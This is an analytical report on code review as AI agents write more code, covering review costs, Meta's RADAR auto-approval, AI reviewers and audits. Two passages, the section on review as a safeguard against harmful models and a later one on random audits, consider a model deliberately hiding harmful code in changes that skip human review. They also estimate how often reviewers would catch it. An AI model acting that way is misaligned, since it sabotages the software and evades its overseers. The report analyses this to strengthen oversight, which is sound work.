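Researchers then have to link each bug to the change that caused it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues first identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "crash", which misses fixes described in other words. Yang and colleagues traced each fix to the pull request that had last changed the same lines. They kept the 1,168 strongest matches, but a language model classified the earlier pull request as the source of the bug in only 736 of them (63%). Tracing lines works especially badly when a change left out something necessary, such as a check on a user's permissions, because there is no faulty line to trace.

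Incidents, such as outages, are closer to the harm people care about. But serious ones are rare, and their number also depends on how well a company monitors its systems and how quickly it contains a failure. One faulty change may cause several incidents, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain may cause none for years.

Companies may also count incidents differently. Bristowe's *Code review is theater now* cites a Faros AI figure that incidents per pull request rose 242.7%, and another that developers merge 98% more pull requests. If both described the same teams, incidents would have risen almost sevenfold, but the article also cites only a 54% increase in bugs per developer. The figures probably describe different teams or use different definitions, and they can't show how much of the harm better review would have prevented.

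### Review as a safeguard against harmful models

AI developers also list human code review as a safeguard in the risk reports they publish about their models. One danger is that a model working on a company's software could deliberately add harmful code, such as a hidden way into a system. Developers generally present human review as one of several protections, along with automated monitoring, and don't claim that it would catch every attempt.

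Outside reviewers, including METR, have tended to accept the developers' overall conclusions about risk while disagreeing with parts of the argument or asking for more evidence. Their agreement covers all the safeguards together, as well as what the models are able and inclined to do, so it shouldn't count as an endorsement of human review on its own.

Detection rates for accidental bugs would probably overstate this protection, because a capable model could choose a flaw that looks harmless. The protection also depends on how many changes people review. If they review 68% of changes and would notice 40% of the harmful ones they review, they catch about 27% of all harmful changes. If a model made five independent attempts in randomly chosen changes, reviewers would have about an 80% chance of catching at least one, which might be enough to expose the model. But at least one attempt would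 almost certainly get through, and a model that knew which changes skip review could put its harmful code in those.

### Whether review is ceremony

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. He claims that AI agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain code to the team at lower cost than people can. When an agent writes the code, he adds, human review gives little assurance, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes so much effort that the reviewer simply approves the change. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the queue grows as agents write more code. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

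The evidence he gives is weaker than his conclusion. To support the claim that reviewers approve agents' code with little scrutiny, he cites Czerwonka et al., a 2015 study that can't have covered coding agents. He also relies on agents' high SWE-bench scores, but METR's study showed that these scores are a poor guide to whether a change is fit to merge. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best AI reviewers caught only about a third of known defects, and it recommends using them to assist people, not to decide what merges. Yang and colleagues report a far higher rate, 71.9%, but that still leaves more than a quarter of the bugs unfound, and the AI reviewers did considerably worse on two large private repositories.

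Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the same kinds of fault when it reviews code as when it writes it. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change merges. This would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Bristowe, who also describes code review as theatre, doubts that they are, because the models were trained on much of the same data. He would rely on automated checks in the release process instead, and keep human review for sharing knowledge and catching poor designs. He also worries that junior engineers won't develop judgement if they stop reading other people's code.

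Defenders of human review reply that review can be slow because it is stopping bad changes. Woodruff reads Chen and Stratton's results this way, though the results don't show whether reviewers were stopping serious faults or mostly asking for small corrections.

Existing records could help decide between these explanations. If review is slow because it stops bad changes, most of the extra delay should fall on changes that reviewers reject or that authors substantially correct. If changes that pass without comment wait just as long, most of the delay is probably queueing. Someone would also have to read a sample of the corrections, because one that prevents a data leak is worth more than ten that rename a variable.

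A more decisive test would give agent-written changes with known faults to an AI reviewer and, separately, to people who know the project. If people found almost nothing serious that the AI had missed, the case for requiring them to look for bugs would be weak. A randomised trial on ordinary low-risk changes could then check whether skipping human review leads to more reverts, incidents or security flaws. The team would also need to question its developers about the code some months later, because defect counts don't measure any loss of knowledge.

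What human review contributes may differ between teams. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. In their theory, the effect of coding agents depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises its reviews, so researchers should vary both. Even if a trial showed that newcomers gain nothing by skimming 4,000-line changes, an experienced maintainer might still need to read 40-line ones.

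## Deciding which changes need human review

A team that can't read every change carefully has to choose which ones need human review. For each change, it can compare the harm a review is likely to prevent with the time the review would take.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a change has passed all the automated checks. Let q be the chance that it is still harmful, d the chance that a reviewer would notice the problem, and L the loss if nobody does. Review prevents an expected loss of q × d × L, so it pays when

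q × d × L > labour cost + delay cost.

Suppose a review takes half an hour at $100 an hour and the delay costs another $30, for a total of $80. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of the harmful changes that automated checks miss, and that each of these changes would cause a loss of $10,000. If a change that passed the checks has probability q of being harmful, reviewing it prevents an expected loss of q × $4,000. The review is worth its cost when q is above 80 / 4,000, or 2%.

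If overloaded reviewers catch only 10%, the threshold rises to 80 / 1,000, or 8%. A change with a 5% chance of being harmful would then no longer be worth reviewing, although it is as dangerous as before. The team might avoid this by skipping the safest changes, which gives reviewers more time for the rest and could raise d again.

When deciding whether to review a change, a team should also count the delay to other changes. In the simple queue model, if a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 8, each change takes half a day on average, including the wait. But each additional change adds about 2.5 days of delay in total, because it also holds up the changes behind it. With 9.5 arrivals a day, it adds about 40 days, only 2 of which are its own delay. A busy team should therefore skip more reviews than it would if it counted only each change's own delay.

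The value of q varies widely. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, reports that about 5% of commits had historically caused incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 305 of 181,052 changes (0.17%) caused a severe incident in 2023 test data from one part of Meta. The two companies may define incidents differently. If d is 40% and L is $10,000, reviewing an average change would prevent $200 of expected loss at Prime Video's rate and about $7 at Meta's.

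A team can do better by estimating q for each change. In data from 2024, the Prime Video model flagged 78.8% of the commits that caused incidents. If 5% of commits cause incidents, the model would miss about 11 of the 50 harmful commits in every 1,000, and unflagged commits would have about a 1% chance of being harmful. With a threshold of 2%, people would need to review only the flagged commits.

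### What the rule leaves out

L is an average, and a team's records may not include the losses that matter most. Suppose one harmful change in 1,000 causes a $50 million loss and the others cost $10,000 each. The average loss is about $60,000, and the threshold for q falls from 2% to 0.33%. But a team that has had 200 harmful changes has an 82% chance of never having seen a $50 million loss, so it would probably set the threshold far too high. An average also does not distinguish a loss the company can absorb from one that would bankrupt it. It is safer to require human review for the most sensitive code, whatever its estimated risk.

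The rule can also go wrong when reviewers and automated checks miss the same faults. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which the automated checks catch 70 and a reviewer working alone would catch 40. If they miss faults independently, the reviewer should catch about 12 of the 30 that the checks miss, so d is 40%. If the checks also catch 34 of the reviewer's 40, the reviewer adds only 6 of the 30, so d is 20% and the threshold doubles to 4%.

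Mistakes can also be correlated across changes. Suppose an agent uses one prompt to make 500 similar changes, and there is a 1% chance that a mistake in the prompt makes them all harmful. If the team assessed each change separately, each would fall below the 2% threshold, so the team would review none of them. But reviewing one before merging the rest would cost $80 and prevent an expected loss of 1% × 40% × 500 × $10,000, or $20,000.

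Reviewers also learn about the code by reading it. If that learning is worth $20 per review, the net cost falls to $60 and the threshold to 1.5%. The right figure is hard to estimate because the value of one person understanding a change depends on how many others already do.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta estimates the risk of each change with a model called the Diff Risk Score. Abreu and colleagues developed an early version to relax the company's code freezes. During these periods, such as Black Friday, Meta stopped most changes because an outage would be especially costly. With a reliable score, it could hold back only the riskiest changes.

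The researchers compared several models. The one in use at the time was a logistic regression, a formula that weighs facts about a change, such as how many files it modifies, whether those files have caused incidents, and how experienced the author is. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a risky file.

The best alternative was a language model that Meta had trained on its own code changes. The researchers showed it the title, test plan and code of past changes, each labeled 1 if the change had caused a severe incident and 0 if it hadn't. The risk score for a new change is the probability the model assigns to the label 1. The labels are unusually reliable because experts at Meta trace the cause of every incident by hand.

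The score ranks changes well, but it can't be used directly as q. Because harmful changes are so rare, the researchers adjusted the training data so that one change in six was harmful, compared with about one in 600 in the test data. To estimate q, a team needs to group past changes by score and count how many in each group caused harm. The table shows this calculation for Abreu and colleagues' language model results. The last column gives the loss per incident at which an $80 review would break even, assuming reviewers catch 40% of the harmful changes.

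| Changes ranked by risk | Share of all incidents | Chance of an incident | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 0.88% | $23,000 |
| Next 5% | 16.1% | 0.54% | $37,000 |
| Next 40% | 46.2% | 0.19% | $103,000 |
| Safest 50% | 11.5% | 0.04% | $516,000 |

Human review is therefore much easier to justify for the riskiest changes than for the safest half. The chances in the table are somewhat lower than they would be for unreviewed changes, because Meta's engineers had normally reviewed these. If the engineers had caught 40% of the harmful changes, every break-even loss would be 40% lower.

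*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta held back only 16% of changes during the winter freeze of 2023, merged 42% more than in the previous year, and had 52% fewer outages. Outages per merged change fell by about two thirds. Meta (2025) also reports that during a major partner event in 2024 it merged more than 10,000 changes that an ordinary freeze would have blocked, with minimal impact on its products. These results suggest that the risk score is useful for choosing which changes to hold back, but they don't test whether the other changes needed human review.

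According to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), teams can use the same risk score in different ways, such as to block a change, require another review or require more tests. The thresholds depend on how much risk a team will accept.

### How RADAR approves changes

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes can merge without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe the system that does this, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Meta introduced it after a year in which changes per developer rose by half and lines per change doubled. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

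Many automated changes at Meta come from RACER (Risk-Aware Code Editing and Refactoring), an AI tool for well-defined jobs such as deleting unused code or moving a program to a new framework. Each job has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions and constraints. RACER writes the change in an isolated environment, runs checks and submits it, then revises it if a reviewer comments or a test fails. At the time of the study, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

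RADAR's requirements depend on where a change comes from. Besides RACER, Meta uses codemods, tools that make the same kind of edit in many places. Some follow fixed rules and others use a language model.

| Source of the change | What Meta checks about the source | Typical risk-score limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule codemod | Engineers approve the transformation once | None | No |
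| AI codemod | Engineers vet its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Clean record over the past 60 days | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, 20% for others | Yes |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call arrangements | Safest 5% | Yes |

A change from an AI codemod or RACER skips human review only if it passes three layers of checks. First, fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything that requires additional reviews. Second, the change's risk score must be within the limit. Third, an AI reviewer checks the code for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting or added tests, and for signs of risk, such as a bug, a security hole or a large structural change. It approves the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

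Limits are stricter for human authors. The author must have a suitable role or have submitted more than 10 changes in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rotation. Interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. RADAR excludes changes with certain files or phrases and requires acceptable automated test results. If a change passes these checks, the risk-score limit, and the AI review, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A second, stricter step determines whether the change can skip the later review too.

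Adams and colleagues don't explain in detail why human authors face a tighter limit. One likely reason is that a runbook builds up a track record by making the same kind of change hundreds of times, while a developer's next change may be unlike the last. The "human" route probably also includes a lot of agent-written code, since developers submit such code under their own names.

A single incident in the past 60 days disqualifies a runbook from automatic approval, as does a high rate of reverts or human rejections. Meta can also block a runbook permanently and pause any use that leads to safety incidents. Daily limits of between 10 and 2,000 changes per runbook restrict how many changes a bad one can make to the shared code. Approved changes from bots wait for a set period before merging, during which a person can still reject them.

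Each organisation within Meta can adjust the risk-score limits. One has relaxed its limit for bots so far that the score has practically no effect, and it relies mainly on the AI review to decide which bot changes need human review.

### What the results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%). It peaked at 25,000 reviews a day. During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Reverts occurred at one third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents at one fiftieth.

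Adams and colleagues conclude that RADAR can relieve the review bottleneck without compromising safety. The incident rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that removing human review was harmless. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they should cause fewer incidents than other changes, with or without human review.

Suppose the code that RADAR approves would cause one incident per 100,000 changes with human review and two without it, while other code causes 100. RADAR's incident rate would then be one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, even though skipping human review had doubled the number of incidents from the changes it approved.

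Selection alone can produce a large difference. In Abreu and colleagues' test data, the riskier half of changes had about 7.7 times as many incidents as the safer half, although both halves went through ordinary peer review. RADAR applies several filters in addition to the score. It also removes runbooks after an incident, so their later changes count in the comparison group. Selection could plausibly account for most or all of the gap.

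RADAR's published incident and revert rates also look somewhat better because they cover all the changes it reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. If none of those merged by another route, they could not have caused an incident or needed a revert, and the rates among merged changes would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate just over half. If people reviewed and merged some of the 203,570 instead, the published rates partly reflect human review.

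The paper has one piece of direct evidence about what human review would have added. Experts looked at every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were. If other changes caused incidents at the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' data, RADAR's changes caused about 18. Even if the experts were right about all 18, reviewers might catch as many as 15% of such incidents in the long run. It is also hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

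The effect of relaxing the threshold is even less clear. The paper gives no approval rate from before the change, and its safety figures combine all 535,290 changes. Suppose 400,000 changes under the old threshold caused 4 incidents and 100,000 newly eligible ones caused 6. The overall rate would be only one in 50,000, but the newly eligible changes would be six times as likely to cause an incident as the old ones. A team deciding where to set a threshold needs the incident rate for the changes it would newly let through.

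Other teams have adopted similar systems. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers (InfoQ, *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, and always requires human approval for changes to certain parts of the code. The team also tracks reverts and incidents, because review hasn't saved time if people spend that time repairing bad code (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026).

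Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is a before-and-after comparison by a company that sells the agent, and better models or tests could explain the improvement. Rapid growth also makes the revert share look better than it is, as it did at He and colleagues' company. But the result makes it less likely that the new process caused a large rise in obvious failures.

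### The "330% reduction" in time

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A 100% reduction would bring the time to zero, so this can't be literally true. Houck reads it as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. The two medians in hours would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

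The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35%. If a change used to take 10 hours in total, a 35% cut in review time could save at most 3.5 hours, while a 70% reduction in total time requires saving 7. Medians don't add up exactly, but this suggests that much of the difference arose outside review. RADAR's changes may have been easier to finish.

### A fair test

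To find out what human review adds, Meta could randomly divide the changes that RADAR has already approved. Half would merge as usual, and a person would review the other half first. Both groups would have passed the same checks, so any difference beyond chance would come from the human review. The analysis should keep every change in its original group, even if a reviewer never gets to it.

Incidents may be too rare for such a test. If human review cut the rate from two per 100,000 changes to one, each group would need about 2.4 million changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than six months of changes at RADAR's peak rate. Reverts are more common and so easier to compare, although counting them misses some of the most serious harm. Detecting a fall in the revert rate from 1.2% to 1% would take about 43,000 changes in each group. The reviewers could also record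 every serious problem they find, which would show what they contribute without waiting for failures.

Meta has already run a randomised trial at the other end of the risk scale, using 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. About half of the changes, chosen at random, got an additional reviewer. Authors who tried to merge one of these without an expert's approval also saw a warning, which they could override by giving a reason.

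Over five weeks, the additional reviewer and warning increased comments by 6.2% and abandoned changes by 13%. The number of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%. Time from submission to merge rose by only 0.45%, and active review time rose by about 1%.

If these small increases are the only burden the additional review adds, it could be worthwhile even if it rarely prevents an incident. But Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure incidents. Some of the abandoned changes may have been sound, and a lower score from the risk model doesn't guarantee a safer change. Some reviewers worked on changes in both groups, so the groups weren't fully separate. The trial still shows that a large company can assign review at random without much disruption.

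### Spot audits of approved changes

A team that doesn't want to run a trial can audit a random sample of its automatically approved changes. A person reviews each one as if it had never been approved and records any serious problem. Auditing after the merge causes no delay, but a harmful change may already have reached users.

Finding no serious problems in a sample of audits still leaves some uncertainty. If auditors would find a serious problem in a share r of all approved changes, the chance that they find none in a random sample of n changes is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%, so finding none in 300 audits is good evidence that r is below 1%. In general, finding none in n audits gives a 95% upper limit on r of about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 audits and 0.1% for 3,000.

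Auditors find a problem only if the change is harmful and they notice it. If they read as carefully as ordinary reviewers, r therefore equals q × d, and the team can use it in the cost rule without estimating q and d separately. In the earlier example, review saves money if q × d is above $80 / $10,000, or 0.8%. A team that finds nothing in 375 audits can be fairly confident that routine human review of these changes would cost more than it saves. The audits would cost about $30,000 in labour and delay, or less if done after the merge.

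If the auditors find one problem, the team would need about 590 audits to reach the same conclusion. Before the audit starts, the team should choose the sample size and the number of problems it will tolerate. Otherwise, it could keep auditing until the results happen to look good.

Audits can't rule out very rare harm. To show that serious problems affect fewer than one change in 100,000, auditors would have to check about 300,000 changes and find nothing. So a clean audit isn't a good reason to stop reviewing code where a single failure could be catastrophic.

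One bad source can also go unnoticed when the overall result is clean. If a runbook produces 1% of the approved changes, only about 4 of the 375 audited changes will come from it. The team should sample each important source separately and audit more of the changes just inside the risk threshold, where problems are most likely.

Random audits also offer some protection against a model that hides harmful code in changes it expects to skip review, but the protection is weak at low sampling rates. If people audit 5% of approved changes and notice 40% of the harmful ones they read, each attempt has a 2% chance of discovery.

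An audit covers only the changes the system was producing and approving at the time. A new agent, a rewritten runbook or a looser threshold can suddenly raise the share of harmful changes, so the team should start a new sample after each of these.

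## Moving review work to AI reviewers and to authors

A team that isn't ready to merge changes without human review, as Meta does with RADAR, can still move part of the review work to an AI reviewer or to the change's author. An AI reviewer can look for faults before a person reads the change, and the author can check more before submitting it. But people still have to check the AI reviewer's comments, and the author's extra checking also counts as review effort.

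### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer is a program that uses a language model to read and comment on pull requests. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a tool that sends several specialised agents to examine a change in the context of the whole codebase. The agents look for logic errors, security holes and unusual cases that the code handles wrongly. The tool attaches each finding to the relevant line and labels its severity, but it does not approve or block the pull request.

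Whether an AI reviewer saves time depends on how many comments people have to check. Suppose a human reviewer would need 30 minutes for a change without help. The AI reviewer posts six comments that take 2 minutes each to check, and they save the human reviewer 8 minutes of looking for faults. The review now takes 34 minutes. With two comments and the same saving, it takes 26. The 34-minute review could still be better if a comment identifies a serious fault that the human reviewer would have missed.

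### How many AI suggestions people use

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of AI reviewers' comments. It covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code, from 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of the conversations.

Some comments propose replacement code. Authors adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents, or about 14,500 human suggestions and 14,600 AI ones. For each suggestion they adopted, authors left about five unused when the reviewer was an AI agent and 0.8 when the reviewer was a person.

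The adoption rate understates how often an AI comment was useful. The researchers also examined 383 unused AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in 24.0% of cases the author had fixed the code differently, perhaps because of the comment. These cases may not be typical, because 85–87% of conversations started by AI agents ended with the first comment. The record doesn't show whether people read the unanswered comments and dismissed them, which takes time, or never looked at them.

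AI reviewers also do only part of what human reviewers do. More than 95% of their comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. When people reviewed code written by people, 31% of their first comments were questions to understand the change, such as why the author had removed something.

The same study is the source of the widely repeated figure that people exchange 11.8% more review rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. Conversations that people started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about 0.2 comments per conversation. The count includes the agents' replies, and agents continued about two thirds of the conversations about their code, so the number of comments by people may not have risen.

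Some of these exchanges wasted reviewers' time. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create pull requests. But the 11.8% figure is measured per conversation, and a pull request can have many conversations or none, so it doesn't show how much more discussion a whole AI-written change needs.

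### Faster decisions without better reviews

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied whether AI reviewers speed up decisions on pull requests. They followed 207 GitHub projects with 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from May 2022 to February 2026. Each project started with no generative AI reviewers, then used simpler ones based on language models, and later used agents that can look up other parts of the project and run tools. The table shows the time from opening a pull request to deciding on it, in days per 1,000 changed lines.

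| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Before AI reviewers | After agents arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 days | 6.0 days |
| Rapidly, starting with the simpler reviewers | 22% | 5.4 days | 5.3 days |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |

The first and third groups became significantly faster. The second group didn't, but it had been much faster than the others to begin with.

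Dividing by the number of lines can make reviews look faster when only the changes have grown. If a 50-line change and a 100-line change each take one day, the first scores 20 days per 1,000 lines and the second scores 10. In the two groups that sped up, agents tended to review larger changes, so the difference in size could explain part of the gain.

A second measure, which doesn't factor in size, suggests that some of the gain was real. In those two groups, pull requests were less likely to take more than two days if an AI agent commented first or several agents took part. In the group that had adopted the simpler reviewers early, pull requests where an agent commented first were more likely to take more than two days. These results don't prove that AI reviewers changed the speed, because the study had no comparison group of projects without them, and teams may choose which changes to give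 to an agent.

The researchers found no matching improvement in review quality, but they didn't count missed bugs. They looked for six warning signs in the review process, including very large changes, missing context and delays of more than two days. The sign that increased most was the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that runs one AI reviewer on every change will always show this sign, however good the reviewer is. But a single reviewer could still miss the same kinds of fault each time.

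When an agent started the review, it often posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. Zhong and colleagues give this as an example of an agent helping with the inspection, but it could equally be an example of someone approving a fix without knowing whether it works.

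### What AI laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more favourable results from their own use of AI reviewers. These figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the tools.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. The 54% presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it doesn't show that people read more closely. The tool found problems in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines. It once warned that a one-line change would break a service's login system, and the engineer later said they would have missed the problem.

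Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25, as much as 9 to 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. The tool therefore has to save at least that much reviewer time, or prevent enough harm to make up for the cost.

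*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly. It proposes AI review as one of several safeguards against harmful code, whether a model writes it by accident or on purpose. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer runs on all internal pull requests and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. She also warns that developers may rely on it too much.

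OpenAI reports that its engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests than those who don't. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI review, because those engineers also use Codex to write code. More than 92% of technical staff use Codex, so the group that doesn't is small, and it may do different work.

According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. On public GitHub, Zhong and colleagues found that about 31% of conversations started by AI agents led to a related code change that was merged. The rates may differ because OpenAI's reviewer is better, its engineers take comments more seriously, or the two measures count changes differently.

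OpenAI designed its reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if this means finding fewer faults. Suppose a change has 10 faults. A cautious AI reviewer posts 4 comments, all correct, while another posts 20, of which 8 are correct. If each comment takes 2 minutes to check, people spend 2 minutes per fault found with the cautious reviewer and 5 with the other. But the cautious reviewer misses 6 faults, while the other misses only 2. The cautious reviewer is a good choice if people keep looking for faults themselves, but it is dangerous if they assume that code without comments is safe.

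### Agents that review their own code

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, in VentureBeat). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies decide they need a separate reviewer.

An agent reviewing its own work can catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to notice that it misunderstood the task. If a developer asks for a discount on orders over $100 and the agent also applies it to orders of exactly $100, the agent may check the code against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. Using a fresh session or a different company's model for the review might help, but the survey doesn't distinguish between these arrangements.

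The survey that produced the 47% figure also suggests that people are still reviewing code. In it, 82% of respondents said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it merged, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool had flagged. It is less clear how closely they read the code, since 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. Of the respondents, 38% said review had become slower since their organisations adopted AI, and 25% said it had become faster.

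### Why reviewers still struggle to keep up

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers use these tools comes from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code, receiving 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026. The response rate was about 9%, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

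AI review was already common at the company, where 82% of respondents had used it. Of those asked how they used it, 79% used it to understand a change and 46% had it write comments and posted only some of them. Most said that review quality had improved with AI (78%, compared with 4% who said it had got worse) and that they reviewed faster (68%, compared with 11% who said slower).

They also reported problems that occurred at least half the time: 54% found that AI comments had missed important issues, 53% found the comments too long or complicated, 46% worried that they hadn't reviewed enough themselves after relying on AI, and 28% found checking the comments difficult or slow.

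Despite the perceived gains, people who used or saw more AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. This held for all four measures of use and exposure that the researchers tested, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

This doesn't show that the tools fail, because a heavy workload can lead people to use them. Suppose developers rate how difficult they find reviewing from 0 to 10. Those with 20 reviews a week would give a 9 without AI and a 7 with it, so they all use it. Those with five reviews a week give a 4 without AI and don't use it. A survey would find that AI users have more difficulty, at 7 compared with 4, even though AI has made reviewing easier for all of them. One interviewee said he had built a review agent when he realised that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

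The researchers also asked how the difficulty had changed since developers started writing code with AI, and again found no benefit from AI review. Asking about change doesn't solve the problem either, because the people whose workload grew most may have been the most eager to use AI review.

The survey does show that widespread AI review hasn't solved the problem at this company. Keeping up had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The reported gains in speed may also be overstated, since developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The company could measure the effect by giving an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams and comparing their review effort, the number of changes they review and the faults they miss with those of the other teams.

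### Returning work to authors

Newman and colleagues also asked which other practices helped most with the problems of code review. Respondents could choose two. The table shows some of the results.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review a change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Explain the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
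| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward code review | 27% | 16% |
| Request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Explain how the change was made, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% |

The two most popular practices both give work to the author. Their popularity reflects respondents' opinions, and most respondents were reviewers, who benefit when someone else does the checking. Still, explaining a change probably saves time overall. If an author needs 5 minutes to write down why a change is necessary, and two reviewers would each need 15 minutes to work it out, the explanation saves the team 25 minutes. Testing, however, can take authors more time than it saves reviewers, as in the earlier example.

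The saving disappears if the author doesn't understand the change either. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were unable to explain their changes more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. An author who can't explain a change can ask the agent to explain it, but a reviewer then has to check whether the explanation is correct too. One engineering manager told the researchers that he asks everyone to run the team's AI reviewer before submitting, and then runs it himself to see whether they did.

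*Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the missing explanations, missing checks and unclear responsibility for code that authors leave reviewers to deal with. A correct bug fix can have a lot of this debt if nobody explains how it works or agrees to maintain it, while an unfinished change can have little if its author says what works, what doesn't and where help is needed. The term is slightly misleading, since debtors normally repay their own debts, but here reviewers do the work that the author left undone.

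The paper is based on a survey of 239 practitioners. They appear to be the same people whose trust in AI-authored changes Rahman and colleagues studied, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents generally didn't reject a change just because AI had written it. They were more willing to review a change if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

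### Rules for open-source contributions

A company can tell its employees to explain their code, but an open-source project often receives changes from strangers who may never come back to answer questions. With an agent, a stranger can also take only minutes to produce a change that takes a volunteer half an hour to review. In the earlier example, reviewers spent 35 minutes per merged change when they accepted 80% of submissions. If they accepted only 10%, they would spend 210 minutes per merged change.

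Some projects have therefore written rules about AI. Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

A **disclosure** rule is the easiest to follow. Ghostty, a terminal program, introduced one in August 2025. Knowing that an agent wrote a change can help a reviewer decide whether to question its purpose as well as its details. But maintainers can't easily detect undisclosed AI use, and honest contributors may be worse off for disclosing it. In the study of infrastructure code, disclosed agent changes did worse than undisclosed ones relative to people's changes in the same repository.

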